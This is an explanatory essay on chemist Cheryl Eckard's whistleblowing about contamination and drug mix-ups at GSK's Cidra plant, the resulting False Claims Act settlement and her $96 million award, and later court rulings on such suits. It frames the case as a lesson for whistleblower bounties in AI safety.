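# Cheryl Eckard, the GSK Cidra plant and whistleblower bounties for AI safety

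## What Eckard found at the Cidra plant and whom she told, 2001 to 2003

Cheryl Eckard, a chemist by training, managed quality assurance for the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) until 2003. She reported contamination and drug mix-ups at the company's plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, and in 2010 GSK agreed to pay $750 million, of which about $96 million went to her, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*. People concerned with AI safety might study the case because she mostly reported violations of procedure, and she received the reward although prosecutors found no evidence of harm to patients. An engineer who learns that an AI company has skipped a required safety test would be in a similar position, able to report a violation but not to identify anyone it had harmed.

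Cidra was GSK's most important plant. It made products worth $5.5 billion a year, nearly all of them for the United States, including the antidepressant Paxil, the diabetes drug Avandia and the heart drug Coreg. These details, and most of what the public knows about events inside the plant, come from the *Third Amended Complaint and Jury Demand*, which Eckard's lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, filed in her lawsuit under a court order of September 2008. The parties settled without a trial, so the complaint's statements about what GSK's managers knew and did remain allegations.

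### The rules for making drugs

Current good manufacturing practice (cGMP) is the set of binding US rules for how companies make, test, store and document drugs. They cover cleaning, staff training, the calibration of instruments and the investigation of errors, among other things. The rules govern the manufacturing process because testing the finished product isn't enough to ensure quality. A manufacturer may test 100 tablets from a batch of two million, according to *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, an explainer from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. If ten wrong tablets got into that batch, a random sample of 100 would catch one of them about once in 2,000 tries.

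Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, a drug is "adulterated" if it contains filth, if its maker prepared it in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it, or if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it did not conform to good manufacturing practice. The last ground applies even if the tablet has no defect. The FDA says this kind of adulteration "does not mean that there is necessarily something wrong with the drug", and it usually advises patients to keep taking the drug. A process violation, meaning a failure to follow required safety procedures whether or not anyone has come to harm, is therefore enough to make a drug unlawful to sell.

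The FDA checks compliance by inspecting plants. If investigators see possible violations, they list them on a Form 483 and give it to the plant's managers at the end of the visit. The FDA treats the form as neither complete nor final, because investigators write down only what they saw and the agency decides later what to do about it. If the FDA believes the violations are significant, it may send a Warning Letter, which its *About Warning and Close-Out Letters* describes as a notice that gives the company a chance to respond. The company has 15 days to state in writing what it will correct, and when.

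The FDA inspects plants only now and then, so between visits it depends on companies to report their own failures, mainly through Field Alerts. Under FDA guidance, a manufacturer has three working days to notify the agency after learning of certain problems with drugs already on the market. The FDA's *Field Alert Reports* lists bacterial contamination among these problems, along with any incident that causes one product to be mistaken for another. The FDA had no power to order a drug recall, so the company made that decision too.

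### Two inspections and a Warning Letter

The FDA had cited Cidra repeatedly since 1991. Its inspection from March to July 2001 found weak laboratory controls and inadequate investigations of complaints. It also found that the plant had not properly validated its process for making the liquid form of Paxil, meaning it had not shown that the process would give consistent results. The investigator recommended a Warning Letter. After meeting with GSK, the agency accepted the company's response and left the company to make the corrections.

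A second inspection, from February to April 2002, went worse. This time the FDA rejected GSK's written response and sent a Warning Letter on or about 1 July 2002. The violations it cited included the release of Bactroban, an antibiotic ointment, contaminated with microorganisms, and investigations of bacteria in the plant's water that had taken more than five months or had never finished. Staff had also cut short the incubation of vials used to test whether injectable drugs were sterile, so the tests might have missed slow-growing organisms.

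In its statement to CBS News for the 60 Minutes report *Glaxo Whistle-Blower Lawsuit*, GSK stressed that its work with the FDA on the plant began in 2001, before it sent Eckard there. The inspection record supports this, but that does not mean the FDA already knew what she would later report. In *For Whistleblowers, Complaining to the Government Pays*, Jaensch and Fleder (2010), two lawyers writing for FDA-regulated companies and with little sympathy for whistleblowers, write that the agency's inspection had found some but not all of the problems in the later cases.

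According to Getnick & Getnick, the FDA told GSK at a meeting on or about 2 July that it would not proceed with two pending approvals, for the diabetes drug Avandamet and the antibiotic Factive, until GSK had answered the Warning Letter adequately and the agency had reinspected the plant. Cidra made both drugs. GSK then promised to make a long list of repairs and to notify the FDA immediately of any problem that could endanger public health.

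On 7 August GSK put Eckard in charge of the repair team. She had been with the company since 1992 and had prepared other plants for FDA inspections. The team had more than 100 members, about three-quarters of them from the plant. It had roughly nine weeks before the reinspection, which was due to begin around 9 October.

### The August 2002 findings

Soon after she arrived, Eckard asked Gloria Martinez, the plant's quality assurance and regulatory manager, to identify any compliance problems that the FDA had not yet found. Martinez presented her answer to the plant's senior managers on or about 14 August. The table lists the main items with the corresponding rule or industry norm.

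| Area | What the plant should have done | State of the plant in August 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Process investigations, which follow any error in manufacture | Finish within 30 days | 283 overdue |
| Calibration of equipment | Check instruments under a written programme and keep records | Over 20,000 pieces in urgent need of calibration; no programme at all for the laboratory |
| Written operating procedures | Review regularly, at most companies every one or two years | 366 overdue for review |
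| Product quality reviews | At least one a year for each product | Numerous reviews more than a year out of date |
| Mix-ups of tablets | Find the cause, correct it and report truthfully to the FDA | Nine found inside the plant; at least seven Field Alerts on customers' complaints |

The problems in the first two rows undermine everything that depends on them. An overdue investigation means that something went wrong in manufacturing and nobody has yet established whether it spoiled the product. The plant kept releasing drugs in the meantime. Uncalibrated instruments mean that a passing test result may be worthless. GSK later calibrated some 20,000 pieces of equipment but did not coordinate the work with its validation studies, so Eckard's lawyers still considered the data unreliable.

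The mix-ups were the most serious problem because the allegations also covered what the plant told the FDA. Patients and pharmacists had complained of finding tablets of the wrong drug or strength in a bottle. The plant filed Field Alerts on these complaints, as the law requires, and assured the FDA each time that the error was very unlikely to have happened at Cidra. Over the same months, its own staff had recorded nine similar mix-ups at the plant.

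When Eckard pressed for a cause, the managers blamed the fibreboard drums that held uncoated tablets, which the plant did not reserve for particular products. Staff did find Coreg 6.25 mg mixed with Paxil 20 mg, for example. This could happen if workers emptied a drum of uncoated Coreg, failed to clean it out properly, and refilled it with uncoated Paxil. The leftover Coreg tablets would go through coating with the Paxil and come out the same colour, distinguishable only by size or shape. A patient with depression could then take a heart drug from a bottle labelled Paxil. Eckard's lawyers did not trace any particular bottle to a particular drum, but the plant's own analysis attributed most mix-ups to the cleaning and preparation of drums in the area where machines press the tablets. Eckard had requested that analysis in August 2002, and it did not appear until May 2003.

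Eckard later told CBS about a second way products could have been mixed up. A pharmacist had reported that an eight-year-old boy's 10 mg Paxil, normally yellow, had been pink the month before, and that the boy had been very sick. Paxil CR, a slow-release version, comes as a pink 25 mg tablet, and the plant bottled both products on the same line. Eckard supposed that some of the stronger tablets had remained in the filling hopper when workers changed the bottles and labels, though nobody has established what the boy took. In its report to the FDA, the company called a mix-up at Cidra "extremely unlikely" and recorded no adverse reactions.

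Getnick & Getnick count 15 kinds of mix-up in customers' complaints and 15 in the plant's internal reports by June 2003. One pairing, of 4 mg with 8 mg Avandia, appears in both lists. The plant was therefore a likely source of many of the complaints, but this doesn't prove it was the source of each one. One customer found Benadryl in a Paxil bottle, an error that may well have happened elsewhere, since the legal complaint doesn't list Benadryl among the affected drugs. The plant's repeated assurances are harder to defend. In January 2003 it told the FDA, about a bottle holding two strengths of Paxil, that it was "highly unlikely that this situation occurred on our premises", although its own files recorded one mix-up after another. GSK told CBS News that it had never lied to the FDA. The U.S. Department of Justice did not address the accusation that the plant lied when it announced the 2010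 settlement, but prosecutors did allege longstanding mix-ups there.

### Eckard's reports to GSK's managers

Right after the 14 August meeting, Eckard called Steve Plating, GSK's vice president for quality in North America. She recommended that the company stop shipping all the plant's products, halt manufacturing for two weeks while it worked out which released batches were affected, and tell the FDA about the mix-ups. She also faxed him the slides from the presentation. The next day she called Janice Whitaker, the senior vice president for global quality, gave her the same advice, and reminded her that GSK had promised to report public health risks immediately. She warned that the plant was heading for a consent decree, a court order under which an outside expert may supervise a factory or the FDA may keep it shut until it complies.

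Eckard had no authority to recall drugs, stop manufacture and shipments, or report to the FDA on GSK's behalf. Whitaker had that authority, as did David Pulman, then vice president of manufacturing and supply for North America. Pulman spoke to Eckard in September and asked for examples. She sent him, among other things, a scathing report by a GSK specialist from Britain on the plant's sterile unit. Shipments continued, and according to the complaint, Pulman's overriding concern was to have the plant ready for the October reinspection.

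According to the complaint, the FDA approved Avandamet on 8 October 2002, which is odd because a reinspection was due to start around the 9th. Eckard came to believe that her superiors had held back information partly because disclosing it would have lost them the approval, and that they lost interest in the repairs once they had it. This is her inference about motive, and her lawyers cite no document in which an executive says so. She alleged that the teams repairing the plant disbanded right after the reinspection, which fits her inference, and that she did not find out until February 2003 because the plant manager who had taken over the repair work from her was sending her false progress reports.

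GSK publicly said it expected to resolve the problems with Paxil oral suspension by the end of December, according to Pink Sheet's trade press report *Paxil OS GMP Concerns Resolved By Year-End, GSK Says After Warning Letter* (2002). On 24 January 2003 GSK managers met the FDA and reported a series of tasks as complete, including a review by outside consultants of about 500 laboratory investigations into drugs that the plant had released despite a failed test. Eckard attended but was not on the agenda. Getnick & Getnick call the report of completion false because the consultants had disagreed with the plant in at least 30 cases, which were still open. According to the complaint, GSK also told the agency that it had determined whether its corrective actions were adequate. It could hardly have done so with those cases unresolved, even if the review itself was finished and only the follow-up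 remained. GSK reported 23 new hires in quality assurance but did not mention that many experienced people had resigned.

In early February Eckard took part in an internal audit that found serious problems were continuing. She told her immediate superior, Diane Sevigny, that she would not join in a cover-up or attend further meetings with the FDA about Cidra. In March she assembled a binder of evidence for Plating and the incoming head of the plant.

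On 2 April 2003 she sent a memorandum to seven managers, five of them senior GSK managers and two at the plant. It set out six areas of high risk:

- product mix-ups
- poor documentation
- computer validation
- the sterile manufacturing facility, including the injectable anti-nausea drug Kytril
- the quality and control of the water systems
- failed tests for contamination in manufacturing areas and on supposedly clean equipment

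CBS News counts nine areas. Skillen (2014), one of Eckard's lawyers, also lists six in the slide presentation *United States ex rel. Cheryl Eckard v. GlaxoSmithKline*, but divides them a little differently. Skillen adds that in the same month Eckard reported that some Avandamet tablets were too strong or too weak, a fault dating from the drug's launch, and suggested a possible recall. None of the seven managers replied to the memorandum.

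### Dismissal and the call to the FDA

In early May 2003, GSK's human resources department called Eckard to offer her a redundancy package. She said she did not want one, but learned she had no choice. Later that month, a vice president took her security badge and escorted her out of the building.

GSK told CBS News that it had been downsizing and that it "strongly rejects any claim of retaliation". The downsizing explanation has some support. The company was still shedding staff after the merger that created it in December 2000, and in March 2003 it asked for volunteers to leave. Eckard at first expressed interest but withdrew it well before the call, which came about a month after a memorandum that her superiors had left unanswered. The timing makes retaliation plausible, but no court ruled on whether it occurred.

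Eckard kept trying to tell GSK about the plant's problems after it dismissed her. In July she called its chief executive, JP Garnier, and its general counsel in Britain, but both declined to speak to her, according to the complaint. City A.M.'s *GSK whistleblower tried to spill the beans to boss in 2003* reports that GSK would not say whether Garnier knew of the call. She then tried the general counsel in the United States, whose secretary passed her on to the vice president for compliance. She described the problems to that official on or about 14 July, and to other compliance staff in a conference call on 27 August.

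That second conversation persuaded her that the compliance department had no real authority inside GSK and that nothing would change. The same day, just over a year after she first urged GSK to stop the shipments, she called the FDA's San Juan office and spoke for two to three hours with Carmelo Rosa, a compliance officer.

She also passed on to Rosa a much weaker allegation, that people at the plant were diverting rejected drugs to a black market in Latin America. GSK had looked into this and closed the inquiry for lack of evidence. Her lawyers called the inquiry inadequate, but they could plead the diversion only "on information and belief", a phrase used for claims that the person making them cannot vouch for first-hand.

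The evidence for the manufacturing failures is much stronger, and some of it comes from GSK's own documents. According to Skillen, the compliance department judged Eckard's report "unsubstantiated". Yet GSK's global quality auditors had inspected the plant in June 2003, the month after her removal, and Getnick & Getnick quote their findings at length. The auditors called for an immediate halt to the manufacture of Kytril injection because of high levels of contamination. They found that in March the plant had released another lot of Bactroban carrying the same microorganism that had led to a recall in 2002, and that the design of the water system let stagnant water collect and microbes grow. They also found that the plant's standard practice was to destroy internal audit reports once staff had discussed them. PharmTech's *GSK Whistleblower Case Gets TV Airing* (2011) reprints a 2010 statement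 in which GSK's head of litigation said the company regretted running Cidra in a manner inconsistent with good manufacturing practice.

Eckard spoke to the compliance department again on or about 3 October 2003. She then called Rosa back and told him that GSK did not intend to correct anything as a result of her report.

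## The lawsuit, the $750 million settlement and the $96 million award, 2003 to 2010

Eckard's calls led the FDA to investigate the Cidra plant. GSK disclosed the investigation on 22 October 2003, less than three weeks after the second call. In an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Neil Getnick Takes Down Glaxo* (2010), Eckard's lawyer Neil Getnick said the FDA drafted search warrants and FBI agents soon carried them out. Inspectors returned in December and issued another Form 483. In February 2004, according to Skillen, Eckard sued GSK under the False Claims Act, a US law that penalises anyone who knowingly causes the government to pay false claims.

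### How a False Claims Act suit works

The act dates from 1863. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, and the person who brings it is the relator. The relator's payment is a bounty, meaning a reward set as a share of the money recovered. A case goes through these steps:

1. The relator files the complaint in court under seal, so that neither the public nor the company sees it. The seal lasts 60 days, and courts can extend it.
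2. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the case. If it declines, the relator can go on alone.
3. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The maximum penalty was $11,000 per claim when Eckard's lawyers wrote their complaint.
4. The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government joined, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

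The same percentages apply to a settlement. When the government joins, the share depends on the extent to which the relator "substantially contributed to the prosecution of the action" (statute text from OpenJurist's *31 USC 3730*). The ceiling is lower for a relator whose case rests mainly on facts already public. The company must also have acted "knowingly", which includes reckless disregard of the truth.

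The federal government joined Eckard's case, according to a client note by the law firm Perkins Coie (2010). She had also sued on behalf of 17 states, the District of Columbia, Chicago and New York City, most of which have similar laws.

### How bad manufacturing became fraud

In most cases a pharmacy gave GSK's tablets to a patient and then claimed the cost from a public programme such as Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes and gets over half its money from the federal government. The pharmacist did not know that anything was wrong with the tablets, and GSK did not submit the claim itself. But the act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another person to submit a false claim, and Eckard's lawyers argued that GSK had done this.

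To sell a new drug, a company files an FDA application describing what the drug contains and how the company will make and test it. The FDA approves the drug on those terms, and Medicaid covers FDA-approved drugs. If an Avandamet tablet contains too little active ingredient, Medicaid has paid for something other than the approved drug, so the claim for payment is false.

The argument is harder to make when the plant is badly run but the tablet is sound. Perkins Coie describes Eckard's case as an example of implied certification, the theory that a company whose products the government pays for implicitly certifies that it has met the conditions of payment. If the company has breached those conditions, the claim is false even if nobody explicitly lied. However, a rule counts as a condition of payment only if it has some connection with the government's decision to pay.

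Skillen argues that manufacturing rules pass this test, because substantial compliance with them matters to the government when it decides whether to pay. An obvious objection is that the FDA had known of serious violations at Cidra since 2001, yet it left the plant's drugs on the market and public programmes kept paying for them. Later courts took such objections seriously, but GSK settled before a trial could test this one.

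### The 2005 seizure and the closure of the plant

While the lawsuit was pending, the FDA inspected Cidra again in November 2004 and found more violations. On 9 February 2005 GSK withdrew selected batches of Paxil CR and Avandamet. On 4 March US marshals seized the remaining stock at the plant and at two distribution centres, in Puerto Rico and Tennessee. GSK had recalled only some of the affected lots, according to the FDA's press release, which ScienceBlog reprinted as *Gov't seizes Glaxo drugs, citing manufacturing problems*. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Washington Report* noted at the time that the FDA called the seizure the largest in its history.

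Paxil CR tablets could split apart, and a patient might then take a piece with no active ingredient or one that released the drug without the intended delay. Some Avandamet tablets did not contain an accurate dose of rosiglitazone, one of the drug's two active ingredients. The FDA also said that several inspections since 2002 had found significant violations that GSK had not adequately corrected, which independently supports Eckard's claim that the repairs had stalled.

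In April GSK agreed to a consent decree, a possibility Eckard had warned of in August 2002. GlaxoSmithKline (2005) told investors that an independent expert would review the plant, and that the company would report any deficiencies to the FDA with a timetable for correcting them. GSK had to post a $650 million bond to guarantee it would destroy or recondition the defective stock. The decree imposed no fine, but GSK could owe up to $10 million a year if it broke the terms. Psychiatric News adds that GSK had to reimburse the government for the cost of the seizure.

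The plant kept running under the decree, and BioCentury's *GSK relaunches Paxil CR* (2005) reported that Paxil CR was back on sale by late June. GSK closed Cidra in 2009. GlaxoSmithKline's *GSK completes previously reported settlement with U.S. Department of Justice* attributed the closure to declining demand for the medicines made there. GSK had run the plant for four years after the decree, so the closure is poor evidence that either the FDA or the lawsuit shut it down.

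### How the $750 million was divided

In spring 2010 the court set the trial for 1 November. GSK announced an agreement in principle in July, and the parties signed the final papers on 26 October, six days before the trial date. Getnick said the timing was no coincidence. GSK may have settled because of the trial date, although Getnick also said that settlement talks had been active for months.

Of the $750 million, $150 million settled the criminal case. GSK's subsidiary SB Pharmco, which ran the plant, pleaded guilty to a felony, paid a $140 million fine and forfeited another $10 million. The remaining $600 million settled the civil claims, with $436.44 million going to the federal government and up to $163.56 million to the states. The State of Maine said it received about $1.8 million.

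Eckard's award came out of the federal part of the civil settlement, which was $436.44 million. Her share was 22 percent, according to the book chapter *The Remarkable Story of Cheryl Eckard and the $96 Million Bounty*, which comes to $96.02 million. The statute allowed 15 to 25 percent, or about $65 million to $109 million. Her $96 million was about 13 percent of the full $750 million. She was also due a share of the states' money and of the interest GSK paid, so her final total was higher.

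In June 2011 GSK agreed to pay another $40.75 million over Cidra, this time to 38 state attorneys general, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Tom Horne and 37 State Attorneys General Reach $40.75 Million Settlement* (2011). The attorneys general had accused GSK of unfair and deceptive practices in selling the same four drugs. GSK admitted no wrongdoing under the states' consumer protection laws.

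### What GSK paid for

Eckard's lawyers, the criminal prosecutors and the government's civil lawyers each gave a different reason why the Cidra drugs were unlawful. The differences matter because only the civil settlement produced a bounty.

| | What was wrong with the drugs | Drugs covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckard's complaint | The plant could not assure their quality, so every claim for them was false | All those made at Cidra, with 20 listed by name | Settled before trial |
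| Criminal plea | Their manufacture broke good manufacturing practice, which made them adulterated | Kytril, Bactroban, Paxil CR and Avandamet | $150 million, none of it for Eckard |
| Civil settlement | Their strength, purity or quality fell materially short of what GSK had told the FDA | Certain batches of the same four | $600 million, including the federal share that paid her award |

The complaint made the broadest case. Getnick & Getnick argued that the government had paid for an assurance of quality it never received, that Cidra's drugs did not qualify for coverage under Medicaid and similar programmes, and that GSK had changed its manufacturing methods without the FDA's approval or knowledge. Any one of these arguments, if correct, would have made every reimbursement claim for the plant's drugs false. The firm also alleged that GSK had obtained approval for Avandamet and Factive by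 misleading the FDA about the state of the plant, an argument that applied only to those two drugs.

Skillen concludes that if the government paid for quality assurance it did not get, it can recover the full price of the drugs without tracing the bad batches. By that measure, if public programmes had paid for only a tenth of Cidra's $5.5 billion annual output, their loss would have been $550 million. Tripled, the damages would have been $1.65 billion, more than twice what GSK paid to settle everything.

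The criminal charge did not require a defective tablet either. SB Pharmco admitted to shipping adulterated drugs, and the section of the law it broke, which Jaensch and Fleder list, covers breaches of good manufacturing practice. Skillen notes that the plea also covered intent to defraud and mislead, which makes the offence a felony. Prosecutors still alleged contamination, split tablets, wrong doses and mix-ups, and they pointed out that the company itself had called the splitting a "critical defect".

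The civil settlement was narrower than the complaint. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it resolved claims over "certain batches, lots or portions of lots" whose strength differed materially from the specifications in GSK's FDA applications, or whose purity or quality fell materially below them. The government did not contend that everything made at Cidra was worthless. The four drugs in the settlement do not include Coreg, Avandia or ordinary Paxil, which featured in most of the recorded mix-ups.

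The government therefore punished GSK for process violations, but it tied the money that produced Eckard's bounty to defective products. The two overlap, since poor controls allow bad batches to be made and shipped. Because the settlement was negotiated, its wording also doesn't show how much the broader argument influenced GSK's decision to pay. Still, a quality manager who could prove that a plant had skipped its checks, but could not identify a bad batch, would have a much weaker case than Eckard had.

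The states' 2011 case came closer to punishing bad procedure by itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction* called certain lots adulterated because the process used to make them was substandard. The case brought in about a fifteenth as much as the 2010 civil settlement. However, it rested on different laws, and GSK had already paid for the same conduct.

### The absence of proven harm

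In its reply to CBS News, GSK rejected any suggestion that patients had suffered, quoting Carmen Ortiz, the US attorney in Boston, as saying that prosecutors "did not uncover any evidence that patients were harmed from these adulterated batches". When the FDA seized the Paxil CR and Avandamet in 2005, it said it knew of no harm to consumers and did not believe the drugs posed a significant health hazard, and it advised patients to keep taking them.

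These statements are good evidence that the seized tablets posed little danger, but they do not cover everything that went wrong at Cidra. The FDA was assessing two drugs, which did not include the contaminated Kytril or Bactroban, and Ortiz was speaking of the adulterated batches in the case. Neither statement shows what happened to a patient who took Coreg from a bottle labelled Paxil.

Harm of this kind is also hard to detect. If someone with depression takes half a tablet with no drug in it and gets worse, their doctor will probably blame the depression. Chemotherapy patients, who received Kytril for nausea, often get infections anyway. CBS News could not find out what happened to the eight-year-old boy whose Paxil was the wrong colour, because drug incident reports leave out patients' names. The prosecutors could win without proving injury, so they had less reason to look for it than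 an injured patient's lawyers would have had.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Will Plead Guilty and Pay $750 Million* (2010) nevertheless quotes the FBI's Boston chief accusing GSK of having "intentionally disregarded the potential harmful effects" of its drugs to avoid losing profits. The accusation was about risk, and the government recovered $750 million without identifying anyone who had been hurt, though some people may have been.

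### What the lawsuit added

Eckard warned GSK in 2002 and the FDA in 2003, sued in 2004, and received her award after the 2010 settlement. Her warnings to GSK and the FDA could not have earned her a bounty by themselves. She had reported everything important before she filed the suit that led to her award, so we cannot conclude from her case alone that bounties cause people to report.

Getnick said that a relator who goes to the government first runs a risk, because the government may proceed on its own and the relator may never get to file. On that view, someone interested only in the award would have sued before calling the FDA. But he also said that going to the government first may have legal advantages, so the order of events proves little about whether money played a part. The months Eckard spent pressing her own managers, despite growing conflict with her boss, are better evidence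 that she wanted the plant fixed. When CBS News asked her about people who thought she did it for the money, she said she hoped their families had safer medicine because of her lawsuit.

By the time Eckard sued, the FDA had opened its investigation and inspected the plant again. The FDA used its own powers for the seizure and the consent decree, and justified them by its inspections and GSK's incomplete recall. They would probably have happened without the lawsuit, though perhaps not without her tip. Paxil CR was back on the market five years before GSK paid the settlement, so the payment can't have caused GSK to fix the drug's production.

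Jaensch and Fleder give the lawsuit more credit. They suggest that companies normally resolve manufacturing problems with the FDA without publicity, and that a dismissed employee's lawsuit turned this matter into a huge case. They overstate the point, because Eckard's call to the FDA led to the search warrants. The suit's clearest contribution was the $600 million civil settlement, since the consent decree carried no fine and recovering money for Medicaid is not the FDA's job. The Justice Department could have brought a civil case by itself, but Eckard's suit gave it a detailed complaint from an expert who had worked inside the plant and a law firm ready for a six-week trial.

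The settlement also had some effect on GSK's other factories. When GSK settled several unrelated investigations in 2012, it signed a compliance agreement with the health department's inspector general. Because of Cidra, the agreement covered part of the company's manufacturing. Jaensch and Fleder advised other drug makers to pay close attention to their own employees' concerns or risk a similar suit.

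## What courts and researchers have since found about such bounties, 2010 to 2026

Other drug makers have settled similar cases since 2010, with very different results for the employees who reported them. In 2013 Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, agreed to pay $500 million over two of its plants in India. In 2017 the US company Baxter agreed to pay about $18 million over a North Carolina plant that made sterile solutions for intravenous drips. The table compares both cases with GSK's, using U.S. Department of Justice figures.

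| | GSK, 2010 | Ranbaxy, 2013 | Baxter, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Contaminated, split and wrong-strength drugs | Substandard drugs and false statements to the FDA | Mould on air filters |
| Total payment | $750 million | $500 million | About $18 million |
| Civil part | $600 million | $350 million | About $2 million |
| Whistleblower's federal award | About $96 million | About $48 million | About $0.4 million |

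Ranbaxy sold drugs that did not match their specifications and pleaded guilty to lying to the FDA. At Baxter, an employee reported mould on the filters that cleaned the air where workers filled the bags, and the plant kept using them. Prosecutors had no evidence that the mould had affected the solutions, so the case was close to a pure process violation. Baxter paid mostly criminal penalties, and relators get no share of those, so the employee received about 2 percent of the total, compared with Eckard's 13 percent.

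A group of whistleblower lawyers cited the GSK and Ranbaxy cases in the National Law Review as evidence that trial courts allow recoveries under the False Claims Act for manufacturing violations. But both companies settled, so neither court had to decide whether the legal theory was sound. Appeals courts have since examined it more closely.

### Rostholder: a broken rule is not a false claim

Barry Rostholder, a pharmacist, oversaw quality at an Ohio business that repackaged drugs for Omnicare, a company serving nursing homes. FDA rules require companies to handle penicillin in separate facilities with separate air systems. According to Rostholder's complaint, a pharmacy handling penicillin shared the business's building and ventilation. He warned his supervisor, resigned in 2006 and told the FDA, which found penicillin throughout the building. The FDA sent a warning letter calling the drugs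 adulterated, and Omnicare disposed of nearly $19 million worth of inventory.

In *US ex rel. Barry Rostholder v. Omnicare, Incorporated* (2014), Rostholder argued that adulterated drugs can't lawfully be sold, so Medicare and Medicaid should not pay for them and every claim for them was false. Judge Keenan held that the programmes did owe payment, even if the drugs could not lawfully be sold. The Medicare and Medicaid statutes cover drugs that the FDA has approved, without also requiring that the maker follow good manufacturing practice, and the FDA had not withdrawn its approval. A pharmacy's claims for these drugs were therefore not false, so Omnicare could not have *knowingly* caused a false claim.

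Keenan also worried that Rostholder's theory would turn the act into "a sweeping mechanism to promote regulatory compliance". The FDA can inspect, seize drugs and withdraw approval, and private lawsuits might cut its regulatory process short. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2014, according to LexBlog's *United States ex rel. Rostholder v. Omnicare Inc*.

The ruling binds federal trial courts from Maryland to South Carolina. Eckard sued in Massachusetts, outside that area. Her broadest argument was that every claim for a Cidra drug was false because the plant could not assure quality, and under Keenan's reasoning it would probably have failed. Her allegations about wrong doses and false reports to the FDA would have had a better chance, since Keenan stressed that Rostholder had identified no false statement to the government.

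### Escobar: the violation must matter to the payer

Two years later the Supreme Court considered a case from outside the drug industry. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by Medicaid, died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents learned that only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy, without disclosing who had provided the services.

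Justice Thomas, writing for the Supreme Court in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), usually called *Escobar*, accepted implied certification, the theory behind much of Eckard's case, at least where two conditions hold. The claim must say something specific about the goods or services, and the company's silence about a violation must make that statement a misleading half-truth. In that case, a clinic's billing codes met both conditions because anyone reading them would have assumed that the therapist was qualified.

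The violation must also be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the decision to pay. The government's right to refuse payment is not enough to make it so. At the hearing, the government's lawyers had accepted that, on their view, a health contractor who used foreign staplers when the rules required American ones would be liable for fraud. Thomas thought this absurdly broad. But a supplier of guns that do not shoot can still be liable even if the contract never said that the guns must shoot.

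To decide whether a violation is material, courts should look at how the government responds to it. Consistently refusing to pay over the violation suggests that it is material, while paying a claim in full despite "actual knowledge" of the violation is very strong evidence that it is not.

This test would have strengthened GSK's objection that public programmes kept paying for Cidra's drugs. Eckard could have answered that the government lacked actual knowledge of the worst problems, because GSK had told the FDA that the mix-ups almost certainly happened elsewhere. In such cases, concealment both helps to prove fraud and prevents the company from arguing that the government knew and did not care.

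### Campie: a theory revived, then a case dismissed

Jeff Campie had a job much like Eckard's, as senior director of global quality assurance at Gilead Sciences. He and Sherilyn Campie, another former employee, alleged that Gilead bought the active ingredient for three HIV drugs from a Chinese plant that the FDA had not approved, then claimed it came from an approved South Korean supplier. Two of three sample batches had failed internal tests, and one of those two had microbial contamination and traces of arsenic. Gilead allegedly told the FDA that all three had passed and later substituted data from new batches.

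A trial judge dismissed the suit because any lies had gone to the FDA and not to the agencies that paid. Judge Molloy (2017), in *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences*, writing for the appeals court that covers the western states, reversed that decision and accepted three ways in which the claims could be false:

- Gilead supplied something other than what the government was paying for. The relators compared this to billing for ten pills of an HIV drug and delivering ten of Tylenol, which the FDA has also approved.
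- The drugs' names implied that they came from approved facilities, which made the claims half-truths of the kind in Escobar.
- Gilead obtained one of its FDA approvals by fraud, which tainted the later claims.

Molloy distinguished Rostholder because the relator there had alleged only broken rules, whereas the Campies alleged false statements throughout the regulatory process. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves out anyone who reports a safety violation that the company has never mentioned to a regulator.

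Materiality was harder to show, because the government had kept paying for the drugs after learning of some violations. Molloy said the relators faced "an uphill battle" but let them continue. He reasoned that the FDA might leave a drug on the market for reasons unrelated to fraud, and that a company should not be able to defend itself with an approval it got by lying. Gilead had also stopped using the Chinese supplier, so later payments were for drugs without the alleged defect.

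The drug industry asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Its *Brief of Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America and Biotechnology Innovation Organization* argued that Congress had barred private suits to enforce drug law, and that the ruling let relators bring them under another name. It argued that juries would then decide how serious a manufacturing violation was, even where the FDA had reviewed it and chosen not to act. Molloy's opinion offers a partial answer, that protecting the government's money is not the FDA's job. But the industry's point about expertise is strong when a relator has no evidence of lying and the dispute is only about how much a missed procedure matters.

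The case never reached a jury. The government promised to seek its dismissal, the Supreme Court then declined to review it, and the trial judge dismissed it on 5 November 2019, according to Arnold & Porter's *At Long Last, Court Grants DOJ's Granston Motion in Campie* (2019). Bloomberg Law's *Gilead Fraud Claims Dismissed at Justice Department’s Request* (2019) reported that the judge accepted that dismissal would save litigation costs and avoid undermining the FDA's decisions. The Campies received no bounty from those claims, although they had won the main legal argument.

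### The government's power to end a suit

A November 2026 ruling confirmed how much a relator depends on the government's support. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor running three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported departures from the trial protocol to her supervisors and then to the FDA, and Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency. She sued, alleging among other things that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated data.

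The government at first declined to join, then stepped in to have the suit dismissed. It said the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies with demands for documents. Judge Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, upheld the dismissal, writing that the claims "remain the Government's to control". Under the ruling, a relator can lose the chance of an award because officials consider the suit unhelpful, even when those officials' own agency approved the product. The ruling does not establish whether Jackson was right about the trial.

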